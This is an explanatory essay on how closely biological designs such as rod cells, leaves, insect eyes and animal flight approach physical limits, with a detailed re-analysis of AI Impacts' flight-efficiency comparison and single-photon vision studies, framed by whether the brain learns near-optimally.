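# How close biological designs come to physical limits, and what that says about the brain as a learner

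## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Living things detect light, sense chemicals, convert energy, lift loads and process information, and physics limits how well anything can do these jobs. For some of them, a physicist can calculate the best result any device could achieve, and a biologist can measure how close an organism comes to it. The gap varies greatly between organs. Rod cells, which vertebrates use to see in dim light, respond to individual photons, the smallest amounts of light there are, as Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016) note in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*. Leaves make much poorer use of light. In *Designing the Crops for the Future; The CropBooster Program*, Harbinson, Parry and colleagues (2021) estimate that temperate crops store only about 0.5 to 1.3% of the solar energy they absorb, far less than a solar panel turns into electricity.

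Natural selection produced the rod cell and the leaf over hundreds of millions of years. It also produced the human brain, which learns. The usual method of comparing a design with its physical limit doesn't work for learning, because nobody has a formula for the best possible learner as optics has for the sharpest possible image. Can we instead infer from other evolved designs whether the brain is near the limit on learning?

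Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI on the forum LessWrong, already makes this inference in a comment reproduced in a question there, *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* He argues that cells compute close to a thermodynamic limit, that eyes work at optical and quantum limits, and that the brain also runs near several physical limits, so it is probably close to the best available design too. Leaves, which he doesn't list, fit his argument less well.

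The answer matters for forecasts of AI. Several researchers model what would happen if AI systems took over AI research, so that each improvement in software sped up the next. In these models, the total gain depends on the limit to how good software can get. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) divides the distance to that limit into two gaps, one from a future AI's training up to human learning and the other from human learning up to the best that software could do. It estimates the second gap at four to ten factors of ten, though it acknowledges a fair amount of guesswork. If the brain already learns about as well as anything can, most of that gap disappears. If the brain, like the leaf, falls far short of the limit, automated research could produce software that learns far better than the brain. A low limit would not by itself stop the acceleration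 from starting. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines that separate question and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulated cases.

### Basic terms

A *reference class* is a set of comparable cases used to estimate what to expect of a new one. For example, a builder can estimate how long a roof will take from how long the last twenty took. This works because roofs resemble one another in the ways that affect the time. It is much less clear whether an eye resembles a learning brain in the ways that affect how close each comes to its physical limits.

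*Headroom* is the factor by which performance could still improve before it reaches a limit. A water turbine that captures 90% of the energy of falling water has a headroom of about 1.1, since no turbine can capture more than all of it. Some of the gaps in biology are much larger than this, so it helps to count them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten: a headroom of 1,000 is three orders of magnitude, and a headroom of 2 is about 0.3. (The number of orders is the base-10 logarithm of the factor.)

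Two sources of disturbance set many of the limits on small devices such as cells. *Counting noise* is the unavoidable scatter in the number of particles that arrive at random. If a detector receives $N$ photons on average, the actual number varies by about $\sqrt{N}$, so the relative error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The error is 10% with 100 photons and 1% with 10,000. If an ordinary light source delivers one photon per flash on average, about 37% ($e^{-1}$) of its flashes contain no photons, and even a perfect eye would miss those flashes.

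The second disturbance is heat. *Thermal energy*, written $kT$, is the typical energy of random molecular motion at temperature $T$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature it is about $4\times10^{-21}$ joules. Tinsley and colleagues give the energy of a photon as about $4\times10^{-19}$ joules, a hundred times as much. This difference is part of the reason a cell can distinguish a single photon from the random motion of its molecules.

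A *bit* is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options, such as heads or tails in a fair coin toss. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits. Bits let us compare a retina with a camera or a nerve with a cable. They are also connected to heat, because under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit must release at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature.

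### Three yardsticks

A design is "close to optimal" only in comparison with something, and people who use the phrase often mean different comparisons. Three are common, and the same organ can be close to optimal by one and far from it by another.

The *physical limit* is the best value of a quantity that physics allows any device under stated conditions, such as a given temperature, size and observation time. Changing the conditions changes the limit. The 37% of missed flashes is a limit for an observer who gets one flash. If the same observer watches ten such flashes, the chance that no photon arrives falls to about 1 in 22,000. Landauer's minimum also depends on conditions. In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physics of brains and computers, Cannell points out that the simple form of the bound applies only to a device that takes unlimited time or makes errors as often as a coin toss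 would. The minimum energy for a device that has to be quick and reliable is higher than the textbook figure.

The *constrained optimum* is the best value an organism could reach given its materials, its way of growing and its other needs. It is harder to establish than a physical limit because it requires working out what else the organism could have been. The usual approach treats performance as a function of many adjustable features and looks for its maximum. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, did this for the light receptors of an eye. They calculated how much information each receptor captures when 1,141 of them form a regular lattice, and when the same number are scattered at random over the same area. Receptors in the lattice captured only slightly more. The arrangement of receptors in a human retina looks haphazard, but by this calculation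 it loses very little information. An organ that looks untidy may therefore still be near its constrained optimum, and the only way to find out is to measure its performance.

The *engineered benchmark* is the best value reached by a human-made device on the same quantity. It can be looked up, but it changes as engineering improves. A biological design that was unbeatable in 1950 may be mediocre by this measure now, even though the organism hasn't changed. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* describes a plan to build a reference class using this benchmark. The project listed 32 candidate problems, including hovering, pumping blood and storing energy, and proposed to measure how long engineers took to reach half of nature's performance, then to match it, then to double it. The aim was to apply any regular pattern to AI. The page gives no results yet, and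 even a complete set would not show how far nature or engineering is from what physics allows, because it would only compare the two with each other.

An insect's eye shows how the yardsticks come apart. It consists of many small lenses, and diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through an opening, blurs the image from each one. The smallest angle a lens can resolve is roughly the wavelength of light divided by the width of the lens. For green light (about half a micrometre) and a lens 25 micrometres wide, which is a typical size for a bee, that gives 0.02 radians, a little over one degree. Bauer and colleagues cite insect vision as a case that comes close to this limit. So for lenses of that width the eye is near the physical limit. It is plausibly near its constrained optimum as well, because an eye made of many lenses faces a trade-off: wider lenses give less blur, but fewer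 of them fit on the head, and the insect then samples the scene more coarsely. Now take a single camera lens 2.5 millimetres wide, about as big as a whole bee's eye. The same formula gives an angle a hundred times smaller. Against the engineered benchmark the insect is two orders of magnitude behind in sharpness, and the reason is that its ancestors committed themselves to many small lenses where a camera has one large one. (The insect does get a very wide field of view out of the bargain, which a comparison of sharpness ignores.)

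If larger values are better, neither the constrained optimum nor the engineered benchmark can exceed the physical limit under the same conditions, but either of the two can be higher than the other. An organism can be as good as its materials permit and still perform much worse than a machine made of something else. A machine can also perform worse than an organism when both are far below the physical limit.

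Cannell claims in his comment that evolution reliably finds "pareto optimal" designs, meaning designs in which no quality can improve unless another gets worse. This claim is about trade-offs within some space of possible designs, and it is closest to the constrained optimum. The person who posted the question restates it as the much stronger claim that biology comes within one order of magnitude of the global maximum. The insect's eye might satisfy Cannell's claim, but it fails the stronger one if the space of designs includes cameras. The stronger claim is the relevant one for AI forecasts, because engineers don't have to build computers out of neurons.

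### The brain's hardware and its learning algorithm

A further difficulty is that "the brain is efficient" can refer to either its *hardware* or its *learning algorithm*. The hardware is the neurons and the connections between them (synapses), along with the energy and space they take up. The learning algorithm is the rule by which the brain changes in response to experience. Both are distinct from the data, which is the experience itself.

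In a computer, hardware, algorithms and data can be improved separately. If someone runs the same learning program on an old chip and a new one, with the same examples in the same order, the new chip finishes sooner and may use less electricity, but the two trained systems are the same. A better algorithm could have higher *sample efficiency*, meaning that it needs less experience to reach a given level of performance. Better data would help even if the hardware and algorithm stayed the same, as a good textbook helps a student.

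Much of the evidence people offer for the brain's excellence concerns its hardware. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* treats energy, space, speed, circuits and learning from data as separate kinds of efficiency, and it explicitly leaves aside how well the skills a brain acquires suit the tasks that matter. Its best-known conclusion is that the brain, given its size, runs within about a factor of ten of the thermodynamic limit on energy use. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues the opposite, and it quotes Cannell's attack on an earlier claim by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the gap is about six orders of magnitude. Even if Cannell is right about energy, the brain could still learn inefficiently, because efficient hardware can run a wasteful procedure. The thermodynamics of a synapse doesn't determine how many examples a child needs to learn a word.

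Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, observe that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI systems consume. The difference could come from operations that use less energy, from a learning rule that needs fewer operations, or from both, and measurements of total energy can't tell us which.

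The division is not perfectly clean, because hardware restricts which algorithms can run on it. A synapse changes in response to nearby signals, whereas a computer can measure the error at a network's output and use it to adjust every connection. Forethought gives this as one reason to expect that AI could learn better than brains do. The brain's learning rule might therefore be the best one for living tissue and still be worse than one a computer could use, just as the bee's lenses fall short of the camera. Artificial systems may have a similar problem. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that even an optimal neural network could be far less intelligent than the best system possible with the same amount of computation.

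It is also uncertain how much natural selection optimized the brain for learning. In a reply to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that evolution mostly shaped an algorithm that learns within a lifetime. He contrasts this with a view he associates with Steven Pinker and with Cosmides and Tooby, which gives such learning a smaller role. If that view is right and much of human ability is innate, people's abilities are weaker evidence that the brain has an impressive learning rule.

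### The order of work

We first have to choose which quantity to measure, because a single organ can do well on one measure and badly on another. Bauer and colleagues point out that the relevant measure differs from system to system. It may be frequency for a circuit that drives a rhythm, or the information captured for an array of receptors. We can then score each case against a stated standard, and the cases must include leaves as well as eyes. The rod and the leaf already show that not every design comes near its limit, so we cannot simply infer that the brain does. We also need to find what separates the designs near a limit from those far below it. Two candidates are the strength of selection and the things that a growing organism cannot build.

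The reasoning then needs testing, because any flaw in the inferences about simpler organs carries over to the inference about the brain. Bauer and colleagues describe a debate in which some biologists want to make optimisation a general principle for deriving how organisms work, while others argue that evolution cannot find optimal solutions. Learning comes last because it is the hardest case. We must define a limit on learning before we can ask whether the brain is close to it, like the rod, or far from it, like the leaf.

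## Choosing what to measure, with flight as the worked example

Flight is a convenient place to see how much a verdict depends on the quantity measured, because animals and machines both fly and many of them have published energy figures. AI Impacts, which drew up the list of 32 candidate problems, finished a study of this one, *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), comparing two animals with nine machines. The verdict in *Flights of wonder*, the post that announced the study, was "Evolution mostly won," but adding one more aircraft two years later reversed half of that result.

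### The AI Impacts comparison

The researchers picked their entries informally. They began with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly, choosing the two animals because both fly long distances but have very different bodies. These three scored surprisingly alike on one measure, so the researchers looked for machines built to save fuel. They found a paramotor (a paraglider whose pilot wears a propeller), the pedal-powered Gossamer Albatross, which crossed the English Channel, and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. They also included several ordinary planes, "for reasons that are now obscure", as AI Impacts admits. They wanted to include microdrones but found no data on them.

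The study uses two measures. The first is mass times distance per unit of energy, in kilogram-metres per joule, so a score of 0.6 means one joule moves 0.6 kg of flyer one metre. The second is distance per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule, without adjusting for the flyer's mass.

Fernandez's *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (2020) starts from the airliner's fuel use of 10.77 kg per kilometre, which contains about 474 megajoules. He didn't know the plane's weight at the time, so he calculated one score for an empty plane and one for a fully loaded plane. For the bird, Fernandez's *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (2020) divides an average ground speed of 12 metres per second by a metabolic rate in flight of about 50 watts. The butterfly's scores are much less certain. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) describes them as very rough,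 and they assume that a monarch soars on air currents for 50 to 85% of its flight, using no more than twice its resting energy while soaring. This assumption matters a great deal because flapping uses about 24 to 31 times as much energy as soaring, according to estimates collected in the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Tactics and Vectors 98/99*.

| Flyer | Mass | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
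|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.6 g | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 5.9–12.7 kg | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 184–397 tonnes | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 75 kg | 111.7 | 1,490 |

In 2020 the best animal beat the best machine on both measures. On the first, the albatross beat the 747 by a factor of two to eight. On the second, the monarch beat the model aeroplane by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000.

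The October 2022 update to AI Impacts (2020) adds the Zephyr S, an uncrewed solar aircraft that stays in the stratosphere for weeks. It beats the albatross on the first measure by a factor of about 40 to 80. The monarch still leads on the second, now by a factor of about 200. The Zephyr S first flew in 2018, so the original study might have shown aircraft ahead on the first measure if it had included different entries.

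### A check from the physics of level flight

A score of 111.7 looks odd beside the others, and simple physics shows why. In level flight at constant speed, thrust equals drag and lift equals weight, $mg$, where $m$ is the flyer's mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The thrust a flyer needs is therefore its weight divided by its *lift-to-drag ratio*, $L/D$. If the ratio is 20, the thrust has to be one-twentieth of the weight. The C21 Project's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying* illustrates the ratio in terms of gliding. With its engines off, a plane with a ratio of 20 glides 20 metres forward for every metre it sinks.

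Thrust times distance is the work done against drag. An engine or a muscle turns only part of its energy supply into this work. Call that fraction the *propulsive efficiency*, $\eta$, counted all the way from fuel or food to thrust. The energy needed to cover a distance $d$ is then

$$E=\frac{mg\,d}{\eta\,(L/D)},$$

and rearranging gives AI Impacts' first measure:

$$\frac{m\,d}{E}=\frac{\eta\,(L/D)}{g}.$$

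The flyer's mass has dropped out of the right-hand side. *Planes II*, a chapter by the physicist David MacKay that Life Itself hosts online, reaches the same result by considering how the flyer moves the air. A flyer loses more energy to ordinary drag when it flies fast, and has to throw air downwards harder to stay up when it flies slowly. At the most energy-efficient speed the two losses are equal, and the lift-to-drag ratio then depends only on the flyer's shape and how smoothly it moves through the air. MacKay lists ratios of 12 for a common tern, 17 to 19 for three airliners and 20 for an albatross. With so little variation in shape, it isn't surprising that all the 2020 entries fell within two orders of magnitude on this measure. AI Impacts had noticed this narrow range and suspected a natural cause.

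Dividing both sides by $m$ gives the second measure, distance per energy. It is inversely proportional to mass, so it mostly ranks flyers from lightest to heaviest. A 747 weighs roughly 500 million times as much as a monarch butterfly but uses only roughly 170 million times as much energy per metre, so it uses less energy per kilogram to fly each metre.

### What the check finds

Multiplying a flyer's score on the first measure by $g$ gives $\eta$ times $L/D$. Other people have measured or estimated both $\eta$ and $L/D$, and $\eta$ can't exceed 1 if the calculation counts all the energy.

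The C21 Project's *Air Transport* gives the 747 a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 at cruising speed and an engine efficiency of about one-third. Together these imply 0.58 kg·m/J, which is within AI Impacts' range of 0.39 to 0.83 kg·m/J.

The albatross fails this check because its score implies a product of 14 to 29. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 20, its muscles would need to be 70 to 150% efficient, or almost exactly 100% for a bird of 8.5 kg. Real birds are far less efficient. In *Flight energetics of barn swallows across speeds*, Macías-Torres, Friman and colleagues (2026) flew swallows in a wind tunnel. They used a carbon tracer to measure the energy the birds burned, and the motion of particles in the wake to measure the energy the birds gave to the air. At best, the swallows converted about 7% of the energy they burned into motion of the air.

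Wind supplies the albatross's missing energy. Sachs, Traugott and colleagues (2012), in *Flying at No Mechanical Energy Cost*, fitted twenty albatrosses with GPS loggers and worked out how they collect it. The bird climbs into the wind, turns at the top, descends with the wind behind it and turns again just above the water, where the wind is weak. It gains speed over the ground in the upper turn and loses less in the lower one, and the surplus makes up for drag. The team estimates that an 8.5 kg albatross needs 81 watts of mechanical power to fly at 70 km/h, more than the 50 watts that Fernandez allows for its whole metabolism. A newer analysis of albatross tracks, *Seabird trajectories map onto a reduced optimal-control bound for dynamic soaring*, also finds that the energy gained from the wind about equals the energy lost to drag.

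The Zephyr fails by much more. Its product is about 1,100, so even with a perfect motor it would need a lift-to-drag ratio of 1,100. A modern sailplane, which is designed for a high ratio, reaches about 60 in the table that *Lift to drag ratio* (2008) reproduces. The error is in AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022), which divides the 56,000 km of a record flight by the energy in a single battery charge, about 37.6 megajoules (24 kg of batteries at 435 watt-hours per kilogram). According to Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun*, solar power is the Zephyr's only source of energy and recharges its batteries every day, so the calculation leaves out all the solar energy collected during the flight.

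AI Impacts also puts the length of the flight at 26 days, which was the previous record. The U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022) gives 64 days. If the Zephyr emptied its batteries once on each of 64 nights, its score would drop from 111.7 to about 1.7 kg·m/J, within the range of the albatross's scores, even without counting the power it used in the daytime.

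AI Impacts openly left out free energy for every flyer, including wind for the albatross and sun for the Zephyr. As a result, the score doesn't measure how efficiently a flyer uses energy. The Zephyr would have scored twice as high by staying up twice as long and flying twice as far, with no change to the aircraft. The score does reflect how little stored energy a flyer needs where wind or sun is plentiful, which is a real advantage but a different one from efficiency.

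If we count all the energy it uses, an albatross that had to flap in still air, with a swallow's 7% efficiency, would score about 0.14 kg·m/J. Macías-Torres and colleagues also estimated that 27% of the extra energy spent on climbing becomes useful work, with a very wide margin of error. At that efficiency, the albatross would score about 0.55. Both scores are rough, because neither efficiency comes from an albatross and Macías-Torres and colleagues find that efficiency varies with species and speed. Still, the scores put the albatross level with the 747 or below it, whereas AI Impacts' 2020 study put the bird ahead.

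### Speed, payload, range and manoeuvrability

The 747 is easily the fastest, at about 900 km/h. Albatrosses can average more than 127 km/h over the ground for over eight hours, according to Sachs and colleagues. The Zephyr flew 56,000 km in 64 days, an average of about 36 km/h. A migrating monarch cruises at about 18 km/h.

The airliner also carries more payload. MacKay puts cargo at about a third of a full 747 freighter's weight, while the whole Zephyr weighs only 75 kg, a third of it batteries. An airliner also couldn't fly on solar power as the Zephyr does. The C21 Project estimates that a 747 draws about 100 megawatts, which would take a million square metres of solar panels at 10% efficiency. Its wings have an area of 550 square metres, and even perfect panels would need about 180 times that.

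Range is closer to a draw, at least among flyers that carry their fuel. Multiply the first measure by the energy stored per kilogram of flyer and the result is

$$\text{range}=\eta\,\frac{L}{D}\,f\,\frac{C}{g},$$

where $f$ is the share of the flyer's weight that is fuel and $C$ is the energy in a kilogram of fuel. Fat and jet fuel are chemically similar, and $C/g$ is about 4,000 km for both. Life Itself's *Planes II* puts in an efficiency of one-third, a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 and a fuel share of nearly half, and gets roughly 13,000 km for any bird or plane, whatever its size. A 747 has flown 16,560 km without stopping and a bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird of about a kilogram, 11,000 km. If half of that godwit was fat, the formula implies a score of about 0.56 kg·m/J on the first measure, almost the same as the airliner's (unless the wind helped). Engineers can go further by giving up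 nearly everything else. The GlobalFlyer, which was 83% fuel at take-off, covered 41,467 km with help from the jet stream.

Animals are more manoeuvrable than airliners. No airliner could follow an albatross through its cycle of climbs and turns, which takes about 15 seconds and stays within 15 metres of the sea, at speeds that vary between about 10 and 30 metres per second. Versatility of this kind can reduce efficiency. Barn swallows, which hunt in flight at many speeds, have a lower peak efficiency than thrush nightingales, which fly mainly to migrate, but the swallows' efficiency varies less with speed. Testing both birds only at the nightingale's most efficient speed would make the swallow look like the worse design.

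### Rules for a fair comparison

First, the designs being compared must do the same task. A sailplane's lift-to-drag ratio is more than three times an airliner's, but sailplanes don't carry useful loads. For planes that must, MacKay cites two improvements that engineers had in mind, which would cut energy use by about 7.5% and 9%. An airliner's room for improvement is therefore small if it has to carry passengers and about threefold if it doesn't. An albatross also has to feed, breed and stay warm, and measures of flight performance don't count this work.

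The energy boundary, which separates the energy we count from the energy we ignore, has to be in the same place for both. This takes more than counting the wind and the sun. The 747's score starts from the heat in its kerosene, two-thirds of which its engines waste, while the Zephyr's starts from the electricity in its battery, after the losses in its solar cells. If we started from the sunlight that falls on the cells, the Zephyr would score even lower.

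Flyers are best compared with others of similar size, because small ones glide worse than large ones, the C21 Project notes, whether they are birds or model planes. In powered cruising flight, a monarch butterfly manages only about 0.09 kg·m/J, roughly a seventh of the 747's score, but it does well against machines of similar size. *Undulating flight saves Monarchs energy, says award-winning study with drone implications*, from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, quotes one of the researchers as saying that even the best drones can't match the monarch's migration of up to 3,000 km.

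Any comparison should also state the conditions it applies to, such as wind, speed and altitude. *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance* (Maywar, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) points out that the motion of the surrounding air greatly affects how much energy an animal uses to fly. An albatross in still air can't stay up without flapping, according to *Optimal dynamic soaring trades off energy harvest and directional flight*. A score for the albatross therefore applies only to a particular wind.

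Finally, the quantity to measure and the rules of entry should be settled before anyone knows the results. AI Impacts looked for more machines after seeing how the first three had scored, and it added the Zephyr "because it stands out as a very efficient plane", so it selected that entry by its result. AI Impacts calls its findings weak evidence, but even a rule that seems minor can change the winner. Its entries had to be heavier than air, which excluded balloons. In March 2025 Aerostar (2025) announced that one of its steerable balloons had stayed in the stratosphere for 336 days. The longest Zephyr flight reported in AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025) lasted 67 days, and Aerospace America reports that it ended with the aircraft ditched in the Indian Ocean. If the measure is time aloft and balloons are allowed, the balloon wins by a factor of five.

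## Detecting single photons and forming sharp images

Light detection is easier to judge than flight because its physical limits are clear. Light delivers its energy in whole photons, so a detector can't respond to less than one photon or count more photons than reach it. Rod cells respond to single photons, but the eye misses most of the photons that reach it, and some machines miss very few. The sensitivity of rod cells therefore doesn't prove that the eye is about as good as a light detector can be, though people often cite it as proof.

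### How a rod turns one photon into a signal

A mammal's rod contains about 100 million molecules of rhodopsin, a protein wrapped around a small light-absorbing molecule called retinal. Retinal is bent in the dark and straightens when it absorbs a photon, which pushes the rhodopsin into an active shape. The active rhodopsin switches on many copies of another protein, transducin, one after another. Transducin switches on an enzyme, and each copy of the enzyme breaks down many molecules of a messenger called cyclic GMP. Together, these steps greatly amplify the effect of one photon.

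In the dark, cyclic GMP holds open channels in the rod's outer membrane, and a steady current of positive ions flows in through them. When cyclic GMP levels fall, some channels close and the current drops. Physics World's *Seeing single photons* describes the last step, in which the change in current alters how much neurotransmitter the rod releases onto other cells. The rod releases less neurotransmitter when it detects light.

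*The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors* (Pugh, 2018) reports that one active rhodopsin molecule cuts a rod's current by 2 to 5% at the peak of the response. In mammals, the size of this response varies by only about 30% of the average. The variation would be nearer 100% if a single random event switched the rhodopsin off. Rods avoid this partly by switching rhodopsin off in several steps.

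Heat can also activate rhodopsin. This rarely happens to any one molecule, because a photon carries about a hundred times the thermal energy, but a rod has about 100 million molecules. Pugh gives a rate of 0.006 false events from heat per second for a primate rod, which is one about every three minutes, or one per molecule every 500 years or so. The rod responds to a false event exactly as it does to a photon, so later stages of the visual system can't tell them apart.

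These events set a noise floor because the retina pools the signals of many rods. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* (Takeshita, Smeds and Ala-Laurila, 2017) estimates that the most sensitive ganglion cells in primates, which carry signals from the retina to the brain, each collect from about 4,000 rods. At 0.006 false events per rod per second, such a cell receives about five in a fifth of a second. The counting noise is $\sqrt{5}$, or about two, so a flash has to add roughly two absorbed photons to stand out. The measured thresholds for the two types of cell are about two and three absorbed photons. The agreement is rough because it depends on how long the cell adds up light, but it suggests that the retina's wiring adds little noise of its own.

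Physics permits a lower noise floor in some detectors. A toad rod at room temperature contains about twenty times as many rhodopsin molecules as a mammalian rod but produces only about three times as many false events. A detector that works at a lower temperature can have even less noise.

### Can a person see one photon?

The first good evidence that rods respond to single photons came from human observers, long before anyone could record from a rod. Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne (1942) showed very dim flashes of blue-green light to people whose eyes had adapted to the dark, and asked whether they saw each one. Pugh counts four main observers, while Holmes, Victora and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the limits of human vision with quantum states of light*, count only Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne themselves. The observers saw 60% of flashes when 54 to 148 photons reached the cornea, the front surface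 of the eye. Hecht's team estimated that the cornea reflects 4% of the light, the inside of the eye absorbs half, and at least 80% of the rest passes through the retina unabsorbed. That leaves at most 5 to 14 photons for the rods to absorb.

Those photons fell on about 500 rods. If seven photons land on them at random, the chance that any rod catches two is about 4%. Observers saw the flashes much more often than that, so single rods must have responded to single photons.

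The team also estimated the threshold in a way that doesn't depend on the losses in the eye. If a flash leads to $a$ absorbed photons on average, and an observer needs at least $n$ to see it, the chance of seeing it is

$$P(\text{seen})=1-\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{e^{-a}a^k}{k!}.$$

The higher $n$ is, the more steeply this chance rises when the flash gets brighter by a given factor. The steepness of the observers' results implied that $n$ was 5 to 7. Holmes and colleagues think this is probably too high, because people who don't want to report flashes that weren't there will say "no" when they are unsure. In a later experiment, observers rated flashes from 0 to 6 instead of answering yes or no, and some observers' threshold may have been as low as one photon.

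Baylor, Lamb and Yau settled the question for rods in 1979, when they measured the current of single toad rods held in a fine glass pipette. Very dim flashes only sometimes produced a response. Pugh explains that the proportion of flashes that did so changed with flash strength as expected if photons arrive at random. Other researchers have since recorded single-photon responses in monkeys and mice. None of this evidence relies on anyone's judgement of what they saw.

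It is much less certain that people can perceive one photon. Tinsley and colleagues tested this with a crystal that occasionally splits one photon into a pair. When a camera detected one photon of the pair, the researchers knew that the other might be on its way to the subject's eye. In each trial the subject heard two sounds, chose which one had come with a photon, and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. Guessing alone would be right half the time. Three men in their twenties completed 30,767 trials, and the camera registered exactly one photon in 2,420 of them. The p-values below give the chance that guessing alone would produce a result at least as far above 50% as the one observed.

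| Trials | Correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,420 single-photon trials | 51.6% ± 1.0 | 0.0545 |
| The 242 with the highest confidence rating | 60% ± 3 | 0.001 |
| Within 10 seconds of an earlier photon | 56% ± 3 | 0.02 |
| More than 10 seconds after an earlier photon | 51.0% ± 1.1 | 0.2 |
| No photon registered by the camera (about 28,000) | 50.5% ± 0.3 | 0.08 |

The effect had to be small. A photon reached the eye in about 20% of the selected trials, and the eye turns about 30% of photons into a signal, so only 6% of the trials could have produced one. Even a perfect observer of those signals would have scored 53%. Still, the main result is about 39 more correct answers than guessing would give, and its p-value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The team got a p-value of 0.014 by combining this result with a test that used ordinary dim light. The high-confidence result is stronger,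 but it rests on about 24 extra correct answers. None of the three men had a significant result on his own. The trials without a registered photon are also a concern, since their p-value is nearly as low as that of the main result. About 5% of them did contain photons, which may explain part of the excess of correct answers.

Holmes, Wang and Kwiat (2017), in *Correspondence*, criticized the 2016 study's statistics and concluded that its data couldn't show single-photon vision. They withdrew the paper in 2018 after referees pointed out that their estimate of the best possible score was too uncertain to support the criticism. They now regard the 2016 study as the best evidence so far, though Holmes and colleagues also called for a much larger study with as many control trials as photon trials.

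Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024) present a more serious challenge in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*. They compared how well people notice a flash in darkness with how well they tell a dim flash from a slightly brighter one. If the brain had access to every absorbed photon, noticing the flash would be easier, because random variation in the photon count grows with brightness. All five observers found it harder. This fits a retina that passes on a signal only when two or more photons arrive close together, and recordings from monkey ganglion cells showed the same pattern in the cells that signal increases in light. They also report repeating the 2016 experiment almost exactly, with more trials, and finding that their subjects did no better than chance.

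That repeat was still unpublished in 2024, so it can't settle the matter either. Wolfgang Löffler, whose Leiden group is preparing its own test, said in *One photon in a sea of darkness* (Vanderleek, 2025) that he didn't know how it would turn out. For now, the 2016 result is suggestive but lacks independent confirmation. The evidence that rods respond to single photons is far stronger.

The retina may gain from discarding single photons. Takeshita and colleagues describe a model in which this filtering raises the amount of light needed for 75% correct choices by about 40% but cuts false alarms more than thirtyfold. The observers in the 2024 study came close to the limit set by counting noise when comparing two flashes, but were far from the limit when detecting one.

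### Sensitivity and efficiency

Sensitivity is the smallest signal that produces a response, while efficiency is the share of arriving photons that produce one. A detector that can respond to a single photon but misses 99 out of 100 has perfect sensitivity and an efficiency of only 1%.

A rod registers about a third of the photons that reach it, according to Holmes and colleagues. For the whole eye, estimates of the share of photons at the cornea that produce a signal in a rod range from 3 to 40%. Holmes and colleagues put the loss in the eye at 90 to 97%, whereas *Quantum detector tomography applied to the human visual system* (van der Reep, Molenaar and colleagues, 2022) gives an efficiency of 10 to 40% between the cornea and the signal in the retina.

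Still fewer signals reach the brain. Takeshita and colleagues cite an estimate that the first connection after the rod loses about half of the single-photon signals in mice, and somewhat fewer in primates. A later connection can remove up to 90% of those that reach it. Conscious perception also seems to take more photons than losses in the retina can explain, which suggests that the brain loses some signals too (Manasseh, de Balthasar and colleagues, 2013, *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye*).

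These losses make every measurement of brightness less precise. If an eye counts a share $q$ of $N$ photons, its relative error is $1/\sqrt{qN}$. When $q$ is 10%, the error is about three times that of an eye that counts every photon.

Engineers have several ways to count photons. A silicon avalanche photodiode uses a strong electric field to turn one electron freed by a photon into a burst of current. An electron-multiplying camera amplifies the charge in each pixel before reading it out. A superconducting nanowire detector is a very thin wire, cold enough to carry current without resistance. When a photon warms a small part of the wire, resistance returns there and produces a voltage pulse.

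| Detector | Share of photons counted | False counts in the dark | Usual temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rod | about 33% | 0.006 per second (primate) | 37 °C |
| Silicon avalanche photodiode | about 40 to 70% | 10 to 1,000 per second | room temperature to about −20 °C |
| Electron-multiplying camera | up to 95% | about 0.04 per exposure | about −80 °C |
| Superconducting nanowire | more than 90% | below 1 per second in good devices | about −270 °C |

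The range of false counts for silicon comes from *Direct measurement of darkness using a standard single-photon avalanche photodiode* (2024), and the camera's figures are for the one Tinsley and colleagues used. Superconducting detectors are the best of these at counting photons, but most are built for infrared light and all need a powerful refrigerator.

Rods produce fewer false counts than silicon for their area, though the gap is smaller than a single rod's low rate suggests, because each rod covers only a few square micrometres. A common type of silicon detector has a sensitive spot about 0.18 mm across. Where rods are densest, about 3,600 would fit in that spot, and together they would produce about 21 false events per second. The silicon detector in the 2016 experiment produced about 100. Rods also work at body temperature. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the experiment, says in Rockefeller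 University's *Study suggests humans can detect even the smallest units of light* that a man-made detector would need cooling and isolation from noise to match the eye. His point about temperature is fair, but a cooled detector can count several times as many of the photons. It is also much faster, since a rod's response lasts around a fifth of a second, while the detector that Löffler demonstrated to Vanderleek can register up to a million photons per second.

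### The best facet for an insect's eye

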